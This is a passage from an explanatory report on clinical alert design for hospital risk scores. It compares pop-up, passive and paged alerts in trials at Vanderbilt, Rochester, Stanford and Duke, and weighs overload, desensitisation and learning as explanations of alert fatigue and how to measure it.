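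The trial may also be biased because it excluded patients who had a do-not-resuscitate order, or had moved to palliative care, before any of the events. If the icon prompted earlier conversations about the end of life, more dying patients would have been excluded from units with the icon, making it look better than it was. Patients without the icon also had somewhat more chronic illness at the start, with an average of 3.5 against 3.1 on a standard index, though the researchers adjusted for this.

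Patients often moved between units with and without the icon, so the researchers assigned each event to the unit where the patient had spent most of that 12-hour shift. Staff could see whether a unit had the icon, and doctors who saw patients on both kinds of unit may have changed their habits on both, which would make the measured effect too small. The trial also took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, in cities in one region, and its results depend on how nurses there keep records. A hospital where nurses write less, or write mostly to satisfy a checklist, may give the model less useful information.

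A fall of more than a third in deaths is surprisingly large for an icon that nobody has to click, especially compared with the Minnesota pilot, where staff recorded few responses to a passive display of the EDI. CONCERN may have done better because its icon was in the list that staff see when they log in, or because it gave doctors new information. The trial can't distinguish between these explanations, since the units without the icon had no CONCERN score in any form. It also can't show whether a number would have worked as well as the three colours.

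## Pop-up, passive flag or page: how the alert is delivered and to whom

Staff could ignore the CONCERN icon because it never interrupted them. A pop-up or phone message is more likely to get a reaction, but it also interrupts staff for every false alarm. Hospitals must then choose when the alert appears, what staff can do from it, whether they must give a reason for dismissing it, how often it can reappear, and who gets it first.

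### The same warning with and without a pop-up

*Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee that compared a pop-up with a passive flag for the same suicide risk score. The trial ran in neurology clinics from August 2022 to February 2023. Some neurological illnesses, such as Huntington disease, raise the risk of suicide, but not all of these clinics routinely asked patients about it.

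When a patient checked in, the software estimated the probability of a suicide attempt in the next 30 days from the patient's diagnoses, drugs, past visits and demographic data. If the estimate was 2% or more, the software randomly assigned the visit to one of two alert designs. In both, a flag appeared in the panel that summarises the patient's details. In the pop-up design, an alert window also opened. In the passive design, clinicians saw the window only if they moved the cursor over the flag. In the window, they could record a decision to assess the patient's suicide risk in person, using a standard questionnaire or questions of their own.

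Of 7,732 visits, 596 (8%) reached the threshold. They involved 561 patients and 71 clinicians.

| | Pop-up and flag | Flag only |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 289 | 307 |
| Clinician decided to assess the patient | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) |
| Clinician then documented an assessment | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) |
| Suicidal thoughts or attempts recorded within 30 days | 0 | 0 |

The odds of a decision to assess were 17.7 times as high with the pop-up as with the passive flag (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 48.8). Walsh and colleagues had expected a much smaller difference, 20% against 5%. Since the two windows had the same content, the difference must come from whether clinicians noticed the flag and opened it. This is strong evidence that a passive flag gets little attention during a clinic visit.

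With the pop-up, clinicians documented an assessment after only 63 of the 121 decisions they recorded in the window (52%). In the other cases, they may have asked the patient without writing anything down, or clicked the option just to close the window. With the flag alone, they documented an assessment after 11 of 12 decisions. Clinicians who opened the window by choice may have been more serious about doing the assessment, though 12 decisions is a very small sample.

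A year earlier, the notes contained an assessment in 64 of 832 visits (7.7%) by patients with similar predicted risk in the same clinics. The pop-up nearly tripled that rate. The rate with the flag alone was about half the rate a year earlier, but the flag probably did not discourage anyone. The trial figures seem to include only assessments that followed a recorded decision, while the earlier figure covers any assessment in the notes. If so, the true rates in the trial were higher for both designs. The software randomised visits, so the same neurologist could see both designs. Clinicians may also have got used to the pop-ups and assumed that a patient without one needed no questions.

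The trial can't show whether either design prevents suicide, because neither group had any recorded suicidal thoughts, attempts, psychiatric admissions or related emergency visits. Walsh and colleagues planned the trial to detect a difference in decisions to assess, for which 75 patients per group were enough. A trial with a good chance of detecting a fall in attempts from 2% to 1% would need about 2,300 patients per group by the usual calculation. Enrolling that many would take these clinics about four years at this trial's rate.

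The absence of any attempts is surprising, because the average predicted risk of just over 3%, if accurate, means about 19 of the 561 patients would have attempted suicide within 30 days. Clinicians decided to assess patients in only 22% of the visits, so prevention can hardly explain the difference. The model may have overestimated the risk for neurology patients, or some attempts may be missing from Vanderbilt's records because patients went to other hospitals.

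The trial is also a weak test of alert fatigue. The 289 pop-ups work out to about four per clinician in six months, which gives doctors little reason to start dismissing them by reflex. The 42% might not last if the pop-up appeared several times a day.

### Replacing a pop-up with an automatic order

*Addressing Alert Fatigue by Replacing a Burdensome Interruptive Alert* describes how the University of Rochester Medical Center, a group of seven hospitals in New York State, replaced a pop-up with a passive design and got better results. The hospitals introduced the red pop-up early in the COVID-19 pandemic. It prompted staff to order infection precautions when they opened the chart of a patient who had reported at least one possible COVID symptom. By 2022 it was appearing about 8,200 times a week, more often than any other pop-up there, yet only 23% of admitted patients with symptoms had the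 right precautions ordered.

In October 2022 the hospitals added a "Not on Care Team" button for people who were seeing the pop-up by mistake. Pop-ups increased, probably in part because the button closed the window without muting it, so it came back the next time the same person opened the chart. In February 2023 the hospitals began requiring two symptoms instead of one to trigger the alert. Pop-ups decreased, but the share of patients with the right precautions fell to 14%, which suggests that the pop-up had been prompting some orders even though staff mostly ignored it.

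In March 2023 the pop-up was removed from inpatient wards, emergency departments and urgent care. Instead, when a clinician ordered a COVID test and marked the patient as having symptoms, the software added the precautions to the same order unless they were already in place. The share of patients with the right precautions rose to 61%. Clinicians had ordered precautions an average of 19.7 minutes after the test, but after the change they ordered them an average of 1.3 minutes before it. Pop-ups fell to 1,449 a week. Some remained because outpatient clinics kept the alert, which helped them move possible COVID patients quickly into a room.

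This was a before-and-after comparison during a pandemic, so other changes may have contributed, but precautions improved as soon as the new order form came in. The result is compatible with the Vanderbilt trial. Both designs were passive, but the neurologists had to notice a flag and then decide to act, whereas the Rochester doctors had already decided to order a test and the software added the next step for them.

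A hospital can copy the Rochester design only if clinicians already place an order at the right moment and nearly all patients need the same response. Neither condition usually holds for deterioration alerts.

The Minnesota pilot of the EDI is a better guide to passive alerts for deterioration. Staff seldom wrote notes about the alerts, which appeared on a passive list. The unit had only about one alert every two days, so pop-ups would have interrupted people very little. But Willis and colleagues reported that only 25% of the surveyed nurses agreed that the predictions were accurate, so staff might have quickly dismissed most pop-ups.

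### Timing, actions, reasons and repeats

Many pop-ups appear when someone opens the patient's chart. The Rochester team found these particularly troublesome because they often come at the wrong moment, such as when a doctor has opened the chart only to check a blood result. They can also come too late. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model* (2024) explains that emergency doctors at the University of California San Diego may have 15 to 20 patients at a time and see a pop-up only if they open the right chart. The hospital chose to alert nurses, who open charts more often. A phone message doesn't depend on anyone opening the chart, but it may arrive while the recipient is treating someone else. Timing was easier for the Vanderbilt alert because the software calculated the risk at check-in, when the clinician was about to see the patient anyway.

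A warning is easier to act on if it comes with the next step. At Vanderbilt, clinicians who helped design the alert asked for a better way to document screening, so the team built a form. Stanford's alerts open the checklist for the huddle, and staff completed more huddles after the hospital made the form easier to fill in. Stanford's phone messages give a 1 in 5 risk of transfer to intensive care or a rapid response call in the next 6 to 18 hours, and include a request that the nurse and doctors contact each other.

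Stanford does not include the score in the alert message. *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients* explains that the EDI's AUROC was only 0.70 in local tests, and the designers did not want staff to assume that a patient scoring 80 was in more danger than one scoring 70. Clinicians had also said they preferred alerts only for high-risk patients.

Hospitals can require a reason for dismissing an alert, which takes a few seconds each time but shows them why people decline. Optional comments are much less informative. At Vanderbilt, clinicians left comments at only 40 of the 596 visits, and most were about whether they had screened the patient and what they found. Only four said that the alert was inappropriate for the patient, too few to explain why clinicians who were shown the pop-up decided against an assessment in 168 visits. The Rochester button shows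 that the software should also act on the reason, so that staff who say they are not on the care team do not see the alert for that patient again.

The same patient can trigger several kinds of alert, and each can have its own repeat rule. At Stanford, the flag appears in the patient list whenever the score is above the threshold. The chart alert that prompts a huddle returns every 24 hours if the patient is still at high risk. The phone message is the most disruptive alert and repeats the least, going out only the first time the software flags a patient in any 24 hours. Like any lockout, this rule can suppress a message about a patient who gets much worse later that day.

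Hospitals can compare alert rules before launch by running them on past records. Capan, Hoover and colleagues did this with three sets of rules for triggering and muting alerts from an early warning score. For each set, they estimated how many alerts staff would get and how early the alerts would identify patients who were getting worse.

### Who gets the alert first

A hypothetical hospital has 400 inpatients, and its software sends 20 alerts a day, or 10 in each 12-hour shift. The positive predictive value is 20%, so 8 of the 10 are false alarms. Each nurse has 5 patients and each doctor has 20. How much of the work each person gets depends on whom the software alerts.

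| First recipient | People sharing the alerts | Alerts per person | Main source of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedside nurse | 80 | 1 every 8 shifts | Reaching a doctor who can order treatment |
| Treating doctor | 20 | 1 every 2 shifts | Doctor may be with another patient |
| Remote nurse | 1 | 10 per shift | Reading the chart, then phoning the ward |
| Rapid response team | 1 team | 10 per shift | Getting to the ward, or another emergency |

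When alerts go to bedside nurses, each recipient gets the fewest alerts, and nurses can check on the patient almost at once. But they usually need a doctor's order to change the treatment. In San Diego, nurses decided which sepsis alerts to pass on and told a doctor about roughly 55% of them. This spares doctors many false alarms, but if a nurse wrongly dismisses an alert, the doctor doesn't hear about it.

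The load on nurses is light only if there are few alerts. Duke University Hospital in North Carolina once sent alerts based on NEWS to its ward nurses. According to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation, this caused significant alarm fatigue and did not reduce deaths or unexpected transfers to intensive care.

Doctors can order treatment immediately, but they may be on another floor when the alert arrives. At night, one doctor may cover 80 patients. In the example, each doctor would get two alerts per night shift and might not know any of the patients. Stanford originally planned to start by alerting only the doctors, because they worked across all six general medicine units, and then add nurses one unit at a time after training them.

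In the workflow Stanford adopted, the software messages the patient's nurse and junior doctors, including those covering for colleagues. The nurse first assesses the patient with a second nurse to check that the alert is plausible. The nurse and doctors then hold the huddle in person or by phone. The options on the checklist include new orders, a specialist's opinion, a transfer, and a talk with the patient about the goals of care. The nurse records who took part and what they decided, and the doctors are supposed to record the likely cause.

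Li, Smith and colleagues (2022) report results from the first two units in *Using AI to Empower Collaborative Team Workflows*. Between January 2021 and January 2022, the software flagged 313 of 3,022 hospital stays, about six a week. Stanford aimed for a documented huddle in half of these stays, because four out of five flagged patients would probably not get worse, and it met that target. Nurses contributed to every completed huddle, but doctors rarely filled in their part of the form.

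Of the 19 junior doctors who answered a survey, 17 had cared for a flagged patient. Half said they contacted the nurse or went to the bedside after an alert, and half said they took no action themselves. The most common obstacle, given by 30%, was that they had just assessed the patient and had nothing to add. But 64% said the nurse had also contacted them. Alerting both doctors and nurses therefore worked partly because the nurses followed up, and some doctors may have relied on that.

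The nurses were more enthusiastic, and almost all of the 30 who answered a separate survey thought the procedure was valuable. Some charge nurses assigned fewer other patients to the nurse caring for a flagged patient. Li and colleagues found that nurses had often felt unable to act when a doctor disagreed with them, and the alert gave them an agreed reason to call. Gallo and colleagues later linked the whole procedure to fewer escalations of care, but could not tell which part was responsible.

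### A nurse who screens the alerts

In 2018 Duke began using Sepsis Watch, in which a rapid response nurse elsewhere in the hospital monitors all emergency patients on a tablet. Emergency department staff receive no automatic alerts. The tablet shows a red card for patients at high risk and a black card for those who already meet the sepsis criteria. The nurse reads the chart of each such patient and phones the emergency doctor. If the doctor agrees that sepsis is likely, the nurse checks that staff carry out the tests and treatment on time. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (2020) describes a programme at Kaiser Permanente in California where nurses also review alerts remotely before anyone calls the ward.

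Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues (2020), in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, explain how Duke fitted the system to one nurse. Duke's team agreed on a limit of four high-risk alerts an hour. In practice there were far fewer, with about 7 high-risk patients a day and 14 who met the sepsis criteria. The first version let the nurse hide a patient for 12 hours, but Duke replaced this with lists that keep every patient visible. When doctors had ordered treatments that staff had not yet given, the nurse originally phoned the charge nurse at triage, who was expected to pass the message on. Duke later had the nurse phone the patient's own nurse directly.

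The arrangement moves the chart reading to the remote nurse, but at first doctors still got the false alarms, because nurses phoned them about every red or black card. Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, interviewed seven emergency doctors and eight of the nurses. The doctors said they were more likely to ignore a pop-up than a call from a colleague. But one described the calls as "completely disruptive to workflow", and another said that ordering blood cultures always brought a call about sepsis an hour later. The software had picked up that doctor's own suspicion of sepsis from the order. Duke later told nurses not to phone if the doctors had already started treatment or clearly ruled out sepsis.

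Screening also adds delay. Some nurses waited for more results before phoning because they felt unsure about a patient with little data, which used up some of the time the early warning was meant to save. If the doctor was busy with a resuscitation, it could take an hour or two to get through. The nurses grouped several patients into one call and avoided shift changes, which made the calls less annoying but could make them later. They also could not see the patients, and one said that she did not argue when a doctor wasn't worried about sepsis. *(A remote nurse can therefore filter out false alarms more easily than push through a correct one.)*

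### Straight to the response team

A hospital can send alerts directly to its rapid response team instead of the ward staff. RWJBarnabas sends red alerts to the phones of its rapid response teams, according to HIT Consultant (2026), and *A randomized trial of real‐time automated clinical deterioration alerts* tested the same route earlier. Skilled staff respond quickly, but a small team has to deal with every false alarm. In the example, if each bedside check takes 20 minutes, the team spends more than three hours of a 12-hour shift on alerts, including 2 hours 40 minutes on patients who won't get worse. During that time it may be slower to reach a cardiac arrest.

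Duke's newer deterioration system, which went live on step-down units in May 2025, uses this route with some screening. The software recalculates each patient's risk every 20 minutes. If the risk is above the threshold, it pages the charge nurse of the hospital's Patient Response Team, then sends no more pages about that patient for six hours. Duke lengthened this interval from four hours at the nurses' request. It also stopped paging about patients receiving comfort care only.

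By mid-April 2026 the system had sent 3,966 pages about 1,437 hospital stays, nearly three per stay. The average since launch is about 12 pages a day, but Duke gives the rate as 8.7, so the changes have probably reduced the number. Many of the pages are about patients the team already knows. Duke is now comparing the number of pages with the number of nurses' notes to see whether repeated pages about one patient lead to any action.

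At Duke Raleigh Hospital, which joined in January 2026, a team of rounding nurses gets about 2.3 pages a day. The nurse reads the chart and briefly examines the patient, so the response team comes only if the patient is actively getting worse. If the nurse is merely concerned, they tell the patient's doctor and bedside nurse. In both cases the nurse writes a note and checks on the patient again over the next 24 hours.

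## Alert fatigue: what it is and how it is measured

Hospitals limit repeat pages partly because they expect staff to respond less well as they receive more alerts. Researchers disagree about what causes this decline, called alert fatigue. Sending fewer alerts should help if clinicians have too much to process, but not if they have learned that most alerts are wrong and the remaining alerts are no more accurate.

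Some of the theory of alert fatigue comes from research on alarms, such as those on bedside monitors. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (Xie, Liu and He, 2026) distinguishes monitor alarms from record alerts because alarms come from sensors, alerts come from rules, orders or predictive models, and staff respond to them differently. Findings about alarms are therefore only a rough guide to risk-score alerts.

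### Overload, desensitisation and learning

The overload explanation of alert fatigue is that clinicians get more information than they have time or attention to sort. A doctor who sees ten pop-ups while admitting one patient can't weigh each one and may dismiss a useful alert with the rest. Irrelevant alerts add to the load because clinicians have to read them before ruling them out.

Desensitisation depends more on how often the same alert repeats than on how many alerts clinicians receive. They notice an alert the first few times and then gradually stop paying attention to it. Two alerts a day could have this effect if they were always the same two.

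The learning explanation is that clinicians learn from experience how often an alert is right and adjust their responses to match. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, tested this on 138 undergraduates, who did a demanding task while alarms went off. Depending on the condition, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, answering roughly a quarter of all alarms when a quarter were true. The other 10% or so took an all-or-none approach.

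Matching could badly weaken a risk score. In the earlier example of 1,000 ward patients, 24 of the 120 flagged patients got worse. Staff who matched their responses to the 20% PPV would answer 24 of the 120 alerts. If they couldn't tell which alerts were right, they would reach about 5 of the 24 patients who got worse, and the system's sensitivity would in effect fall from 60% to 12%. Clinicians can usually do better, because they know more about their patients than the students knew about the alarms.

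Matching the response rate to the PPV is also only partly reasonable. If a clinician thinks a 10% risk is worth a bedside check, an alert with a PPV of 20% is worth answering unless there is another reason to doubt it. Answering only one in five of these alerts saves time but loses most of the benefit. The students who answered all alarms or none were closer to what decision curve analysis would recommend, provided they chose "all" when the alarms were worth answering.

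Rayo and Moffatt-Bruce (2015), in *Alarm system management*, reviewed the research on clinical alarms and favored learning as the explanation for poor responses. The factor most often linked to how staff responded was informativeness, the share of alarms that correctly signal an event, which is close to the PPV. It ranged from 1% to 20% across health care. They found no support for the idea that the total number of alarms directly causes poor responses. A web page from Rayo's research group at Ohio State University makes the same argument in its title, *The problem isn’t “alarm fatigue”, it’s alarms’ low informativeness*.

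The three explanations make different predictions if a hospital changes only one thing at a time.

| Change | Overload | Desensitisation | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as many alerts, equally accurate | Responses improve | Responses decline more slowly | No change |
| Same number, twice as accurate | Some improvement, because there is less to sort | No change | Response rate roughly doubles |
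| Same number and accuracy, but fewer repeats | No gain, as unfamiliar alerts take longer to read | Responses improve | No change |

Hospitals rarely change the number of alerts without also changing their positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that are correct. Suppose a ward gets 100 alerts a week, of which 10 are correct. If the hospital removes 50 at random, about 5 of the remaining 50 are correct and the PPV stays at about 10%. If it removes 50 false alarms instead, all 10 correct alerts remain and the PPV doubles to 20%. Any improvement after the second change could be explained by overload, because clinicians get fewer alerts, or by learning, because they find that alerts are correct more often.

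*Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* (2018), a small simulation study, compared 15 participants who had default monitor alarms with 15 whose alarms the researchers had adjusted to the patients' conditions. The second group had fewer alarms and answered a larger share of them. Participants who felt a heavier workload answered fewer alarms, and workload accounted for 29% of the variation in responses. But the adjusted alarms were presumably also more relevant, so the study doesn't show whether the second group answered a larger share because there were fewer alarms or because the alarms were more relevant.

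### The New York test of overload and desensitisation

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested overload and desensitisation as explanations for alert fatigue, using records from a network of community health centres in and around New York City. From January 2010 to June 2013, the 112 primary care clinicians in the study (93 physicians and 19 nurse practitioners) received 1,266,325 reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations and diabetes tests, and 326,203 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The study counted a reminder as accepted if the clinician clicked "accept" or opened the set of orders it suggested.

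If overload causes alert fatigue, clinicians with more work, more complicated patients or more uninformative alerts should accept a smaller share of their alerts. Ancker and colleagues had more than a million alerts, too many to judge individually, so they used repeats as a stand-in for uninformative alerts. A repeat was the same alert to the same clinician about the same patient within a year. About a quarter of reminders and a third of drug alerts were repeats.

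Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats. Those who got more than the median of 3.2 reminders per visit accepted 15.8% of them, compared with 26.7% for the rest. The number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year made no difference to acceptance.

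The 30% is a relative drop, and the number of accepted reminders can change much less. Suppose a clinician who gets three reminders per visit accepts 20% of them, or 0.6 per visit. With four reminders, the acceptance rate falls to 14%, or 0.56 per visit, and with two it rises to about 29%, or 0.57 per visit. Clinicians may have time to deal with only a limited number of reminders per visit, which would be consistent with overload. If so, removing reminders would raise the acceptance rate without getting more patients vaccinated.

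The result for repeats also has other possible explanations. Ancker and colleagues chose repeats because they are probably uninformative, so the learning explanation predicts the same pattern, and they mention probability matching as a possible cause. Accepting few reminders may itself lead to more repeats, because a reminder about an overdue test probably disappears once the clinician orders the test and comes back if they don't. In a series of repeated reminders, clinicians overrode 87.9% of the later ones if they had overridden the first, and 51.9% if they had accepted it.

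To test for desensitisation, in which repetition dulls the response to alerts, Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders from the month they first appeared. If it occurred, acceptance should have started high and fallen. Only the reminder for flu vaccination in people over 65 followed that pattern, probably because more patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere as the season went on. Acceptance of two others rose slowly for six months and then slowly declined, and the remaining three had no clear trend.

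Six reminders are too few to rule out desensitisation. The clinicians were already getting about 4,000 reminders a year, so they may have been used to pop-ups in general before any of the six arrived. Ancker and colleagues cite an earlier study of alerts asking doctors to recruit patients for a clinical trial, in which the response rate did fall, from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks. They also cite a study of public health messages sent by email, fax or text message. In that study, the odds of remembering a message's content were 41% lower for each additional message per week, which fits overload.

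None of the three explanations accounts for the difference between professions. Nurse practitioners accepted 0.9% of drug alerts and physicians 0.2%, in the same clinics and with the same software. Ancker and colleagues suggest that nurse practitioners may have less training in pharmacology or follow guidelines more closely. Acceptance of drug alerts was so low that it could hardly fall further, so these alerts were of little use for testing anything else.

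### What clinicians describe

Click records don't show what a clinician was thinking. Newton and colleagues interviewed 20 junior doctors from 10 hospitals in three Australian states between August 2024 and March 2025. The doctors used "alert fatigue" for three different experiences.

Some doctors failed to notice alerts, mostly passive ones. One called alerts "part of the furniture". Others recognised an alert from its title or layout and dismissed it without reading the rest, which one compared to the arcade game whack-a-mole. Many of these doctors did not feel tired by the alerts and thought they were working efficiently. The alerts doctors found exhausting were the ones that were hard to interpret or act on, and some doctors eventually began overriding these quickly to save effort.

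The most fatigued doctors were sometimes the ones still reading their alerts, and a doctor who missed an important warning might report no fatigue. Surveying staff only about whether alerts tire them could therefore make a ward look healthy because everyone there had stopped reading the alerts.

The interviews partly support each explanation. Doctors said they coped less well with alerts on ward rounds and after-hours shifts, and one described getting up to 10 alerts in one encounter, which fits overload. Another described desensitisation, saying that changing an alert's colour would not help for long because after 20 appearances in a day people stop paying attention "regardless of whether it's in red or rainbow or purple". This casts doubt on redesigning an alert's appearance as a remedy. A third compared constant repetition to "the boy who cried wolf", which fits learning. The doctors rarely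 blamed the number of alerts alone and complained mainly when alerts were irrelevant or repetitive, or when several arrived at once.

They also described influences that counting alerts would not reveal. New doctors copied colleagues who clicked past pop-ups. Alerts sent to a whole team got less attention because, as one doctor put it, "if it was sent to everyone, it's everyone's job". Hospitals that send the same deterioration alert to the nurse and several doctors may have the same problem. Some doctors paid closer attention after making a mistake but said the old habit came back.

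As far as Newton and colleagues knew, none of the 20 had used alerts based on machine-learned scores. Khan and Schnipper offer a little evidence on such alerts from interviews with 15 clinicians at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston in 2023 and 2024. The clinicians seldom found sepsis pop-ups accurate or informative, and one said, "I don't think I've ever caught new sepsis because of it." Yet clinicians also said they would tolerate false alarms for something as serious as sepsis. They seem to have objected less to false alarms than to correct alerts that told them nothing new. Such alerts count as successes in the PPV, so a clinician can reasonably learn to ignore an alert with a high PPV.

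In the Boston study, only 4 of about 444 clinicians answered the first emails, and the researchers recruited the other 11 participants through colleagues, so people with strong views about alerts may be overrepresented.

Surveys reach more people, but their results depend on the wording. *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* (Takizawa, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) reports a February 2022 survey of doctors and dentists at a Japanese university hospital, a quarter of whom replied. Of the 150 respondents who prescribed drugs, 81% said there were too many alerts and 55% said they sometimes dismissed alerts without checking the content. But 76% found alerts useful, and 51% agreed that the number and content of the alerts were appropriate for them. At least 49 of the 150 therefore said both that there were too many alerts and that the number was appropriate for them.

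### Why override rates do not measure fatigue

Researchers most often judge alert fatigue by how many alerts staff get and how many they override. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) looked for better measures in earlier systematic reviews of alerts sent to physicians. Of the 22 reviews they found that reported at least one figure about alerts, only one stated how to tell whether alert fatigue was present, and it used the number of alerts. Twelve reviews reported the number of alerts, ten the override rate and ten the acceptance rate, but only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate.

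A high override rate is weak evidence of fatigue because many overrides are correct. Ray and colleagues also argue that if fatigue were the cause, clinicians would dismiss all types of alert at similarly high rates, and the most relevant type would have the most wrong overrides. In a study of outpatient drug alerts that they discuss, override rates varied widely by type, and drug interaction alerts had the largest share of wrong overrides but not the highest override rate. The doctors may have misjudged how serious the interactions were, or the alerts may have presented them poorly. If so, hospitals should make the severity clearer, and cutting the number of interaction alerts could remove some that patients need.

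Differences in override rates between alert types are better evidence against overload than against learning as an explanation of alert fatigue. Clinicians who learn from experience would learn separately about each type of alert, so their override rates would differ by type. These differences could therefore arise because a hospital sent too many bad alerts of one type and its staff learned to ignore them.

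Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue as a statistically significant and sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses to alerts from an earlier baseline, after adjusting for other influences such as a busy season. Reviewers would first have to judge, by explicit criteria, which responses were appropriate. The fall has to last because a bad week can lower the rate temporarily. Ray and colleagues call the proposal hypothetical, and nobody has yet validated it.

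In a hypothetical example, two wards each get 100 alerts a month. In January the wards are identical. In June, ward A's patients are healthier, so fewer of its alerts require action, while ward B's patients are as sick as before.

| | Both wards, January | Ward A, June | Ward B, June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Alerts that called for action | 30 | 10 | 30 |
| Of those, alerts staff acted on | 27 | 9 | 9 |
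| Other alerts staff acted on | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Override rate | 70% | 90% | 90% |
| Response to alerts that called for action | 90% | 90% | 30% |

The override rate rises from 70% to 90% on both wards, so a manager who tracked only overrides would see the same problem on each. Staff on ward A still respond to nine in ten of the alerts that matter, but staff on ward B now miss 21 of 30. Ward B's misses would count as fatigue if they continued and nothing else explained them. Ward A needs a more accurate alert before its staff lose patience, and someone urgently needs to find out what staff on ward B are missing.

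Someone has to review the charts behind the 100 alerts to make this calculation, and the result is uncertain when the numbers are small. If staff on ward A had missed three more of the ten important alerts, possibly by chance, their response rate would have fallen to 60%. A ward this size would therefore need several months of data.

Finding a baseline is harder. A hospital that has used pop-ups for 15 years has no record of how staff responded before they got used to them, and staff who see a new alert may already dismiss most alerts. Junior doctors also move between hospitals. If each new group starts out attentive and tires within months, the ward's average response rate may stay level while each individual's declines. Following individual clinicians from their first month would avoid this problem.

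### A fall in responses at UCLA

In *Distinct components of alert fatigue in physicians’ responses*, Murad, Tsugawa and colleagues (2022) followed one passive alert in outpatient clinics at the University of California, Los Angeles. The study covered 55,649 visits to 418 physicians from September 2017 to February 2021. The alert appeared when a patient's answers to a standard questionnaire suggested at least mild depression. Doctors could respond by adding a diagnosis, opening guidance, or recording what they had done.

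At first, doctors responded to the depression alert in 50% to 60% of visits. In June 2019 the average number of other reminders in the same visit rose from 0.6 to 1.2, and the response rate then declined gradually over many months. The decline began before a major software upgrade in November 2019 and before the pandemic, so neither could have started it.

Murad and colleagues also compared visits by how many reminders of any kind the doctor had seen in the previous 90 days, after adjusting for differences among doctors and among patients.

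| Reminders seen in the previous 90 days | Response to the depression alert |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 125 | 39% |
| 125 to 333 | 42% |
| 334 to 720 | 32% |
| More than 720 | 20% |

The response rose slightly before it fell, so a moderate number of reminders did not reduce it. Recent exposure mattered more than other reminders in the same visit, which lowered the response only from 35% with none to 30% with three or more. The overload from recent exposure builds up over weeks, unlike the overload in the New York data. Learning about this particular alert does not easily explain the fall, because the questionnaire score that triggered it stayed the same. Doctors may instead have learned that reminders in general were seldom worth opening.

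The evidence falls short of the measure Ray and colleagues propose. A doctor who discussed depression with the patient and wrote it in the notes, but clicked nothing in the alert, counted as not responding. The alert also appeared for patients whose depression was already on record, for whom ignoring it may have been right. Reminders increased over the same months that responses fell, so anything else that changed gradually in those months could have contributed to the fall.

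Doctors still distinguished between patients, as the odds of a response rose by about 5% with each extra point on the depression score, which the alert displayed at the top. Murad and colleagues recommend showing such figures in alerts for this reason, whereas Stanford leaves the EDI score out of its messages. The two choices are compatible if the depression score indicates how ill a patient is more reliably than a few extra points on the EDI do.

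### How many alerts, and how much time

Counts of alerts measure burden, which may or may not lead to fatigue. They vary enormously, mainly because researchers count different things.

| Setting | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York health centres, 2010–2013 | Care reminders, and drug interaction and allergy alerts | Median of 4,227 reminders and 966 drug alerts per clinician per year |
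| Duke University Health System, 2015–2016 | The 75 most common pop-ups, without drug interaction and duplicate-drug alerts | Median of 12 per clinician per month |
| UCLA clinics, 2017–2021 | Care reminders, without drug alerts | More than 333 in the previous 90 days for the doctor in half of the visits studied |
| Japanese university hospital, 2022 | Two types of prescription pop-up | About 13,000 a month across the hospital |

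The Duke figures come from *Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System* (Elias, Peterson and colleagues, 2019), which also measured how long each pop-up stayed open. The system produced 72,155 pop-ups a month, and doctors, physician assistants and nurse practitioners spent 5,786 minutes (about 96 hours) on them. That averages less than three minutes a month for each person who saw patients.

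The 5% of clinicians with the most alerts received 41% of all alerts, an average of 169 a month, and spent about 13 minutes on them. Residents were overrepresented in this group. A hospital that looks only at the median of 12 would miss this group's burden.

Elias and colleagues concluded that reading time is too short to cause alert fatigue and that interruptions are the more likely cause. Their timer stopped when the pop-up closed, so the measurement excluded the time people took to return to their previous task. One of the Australian doctors described holding six pieces of information in mind and forgetting two when an alert appeared.

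The time a pop-up stays open is easy to record, but it is an ambiguous measure of fatigue. At Duke, clinicians closed 67% of inpatient pop-ups in under three seconds. They kept pop-ups about patient safety open longer, for a median of 5.2 seconds, but these were also rarer and more often required a typed answer. After Duke introduced an alert about high blood pressure, the median time it stayed open fell from 10 seconds in the first two months to 6 seconds in the third, then held steady. This drop could be due to desensitisation or to doctors learning where to click.

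Screen time is also a poor measure of the burden of risk-score alerts, since most of the work happens at the bedside. If staff at the hypothetical hospital with 20 deterioration alerts a day spent 20 minutes checking each flagged patient, they would need about 200 hours a month. Duke's clinicians spent half that time on all 72,155 pop-ups, so counting alerts would also understate the work of responding to the hospital's 600 alerts a month.

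## Overriding, ignoring and wrongly obeying alerts

Most of the evidence on how clinicians respond to warnings comes from drug alerts, because each one ends in a recorded choice to keep, change or cancel an order, and researchers can check whether that choice was sound. Responses to risk-score alerts are recorded much less clearly.

### Where the 49 to 96% range comes from

Articles on alert fatigue often state that clinicians override 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. The range comes from *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (2006), a review of 17 papers. Its first author, Heleen van der Sijs, was a project leader for the ordering software at Erasmus University Medical Center in Rotterdam, where doctors admitted confirming orders without reading the alerts. Her doctoral thesis, *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2009), includes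 the review as a chapter and lists the rates study by study.

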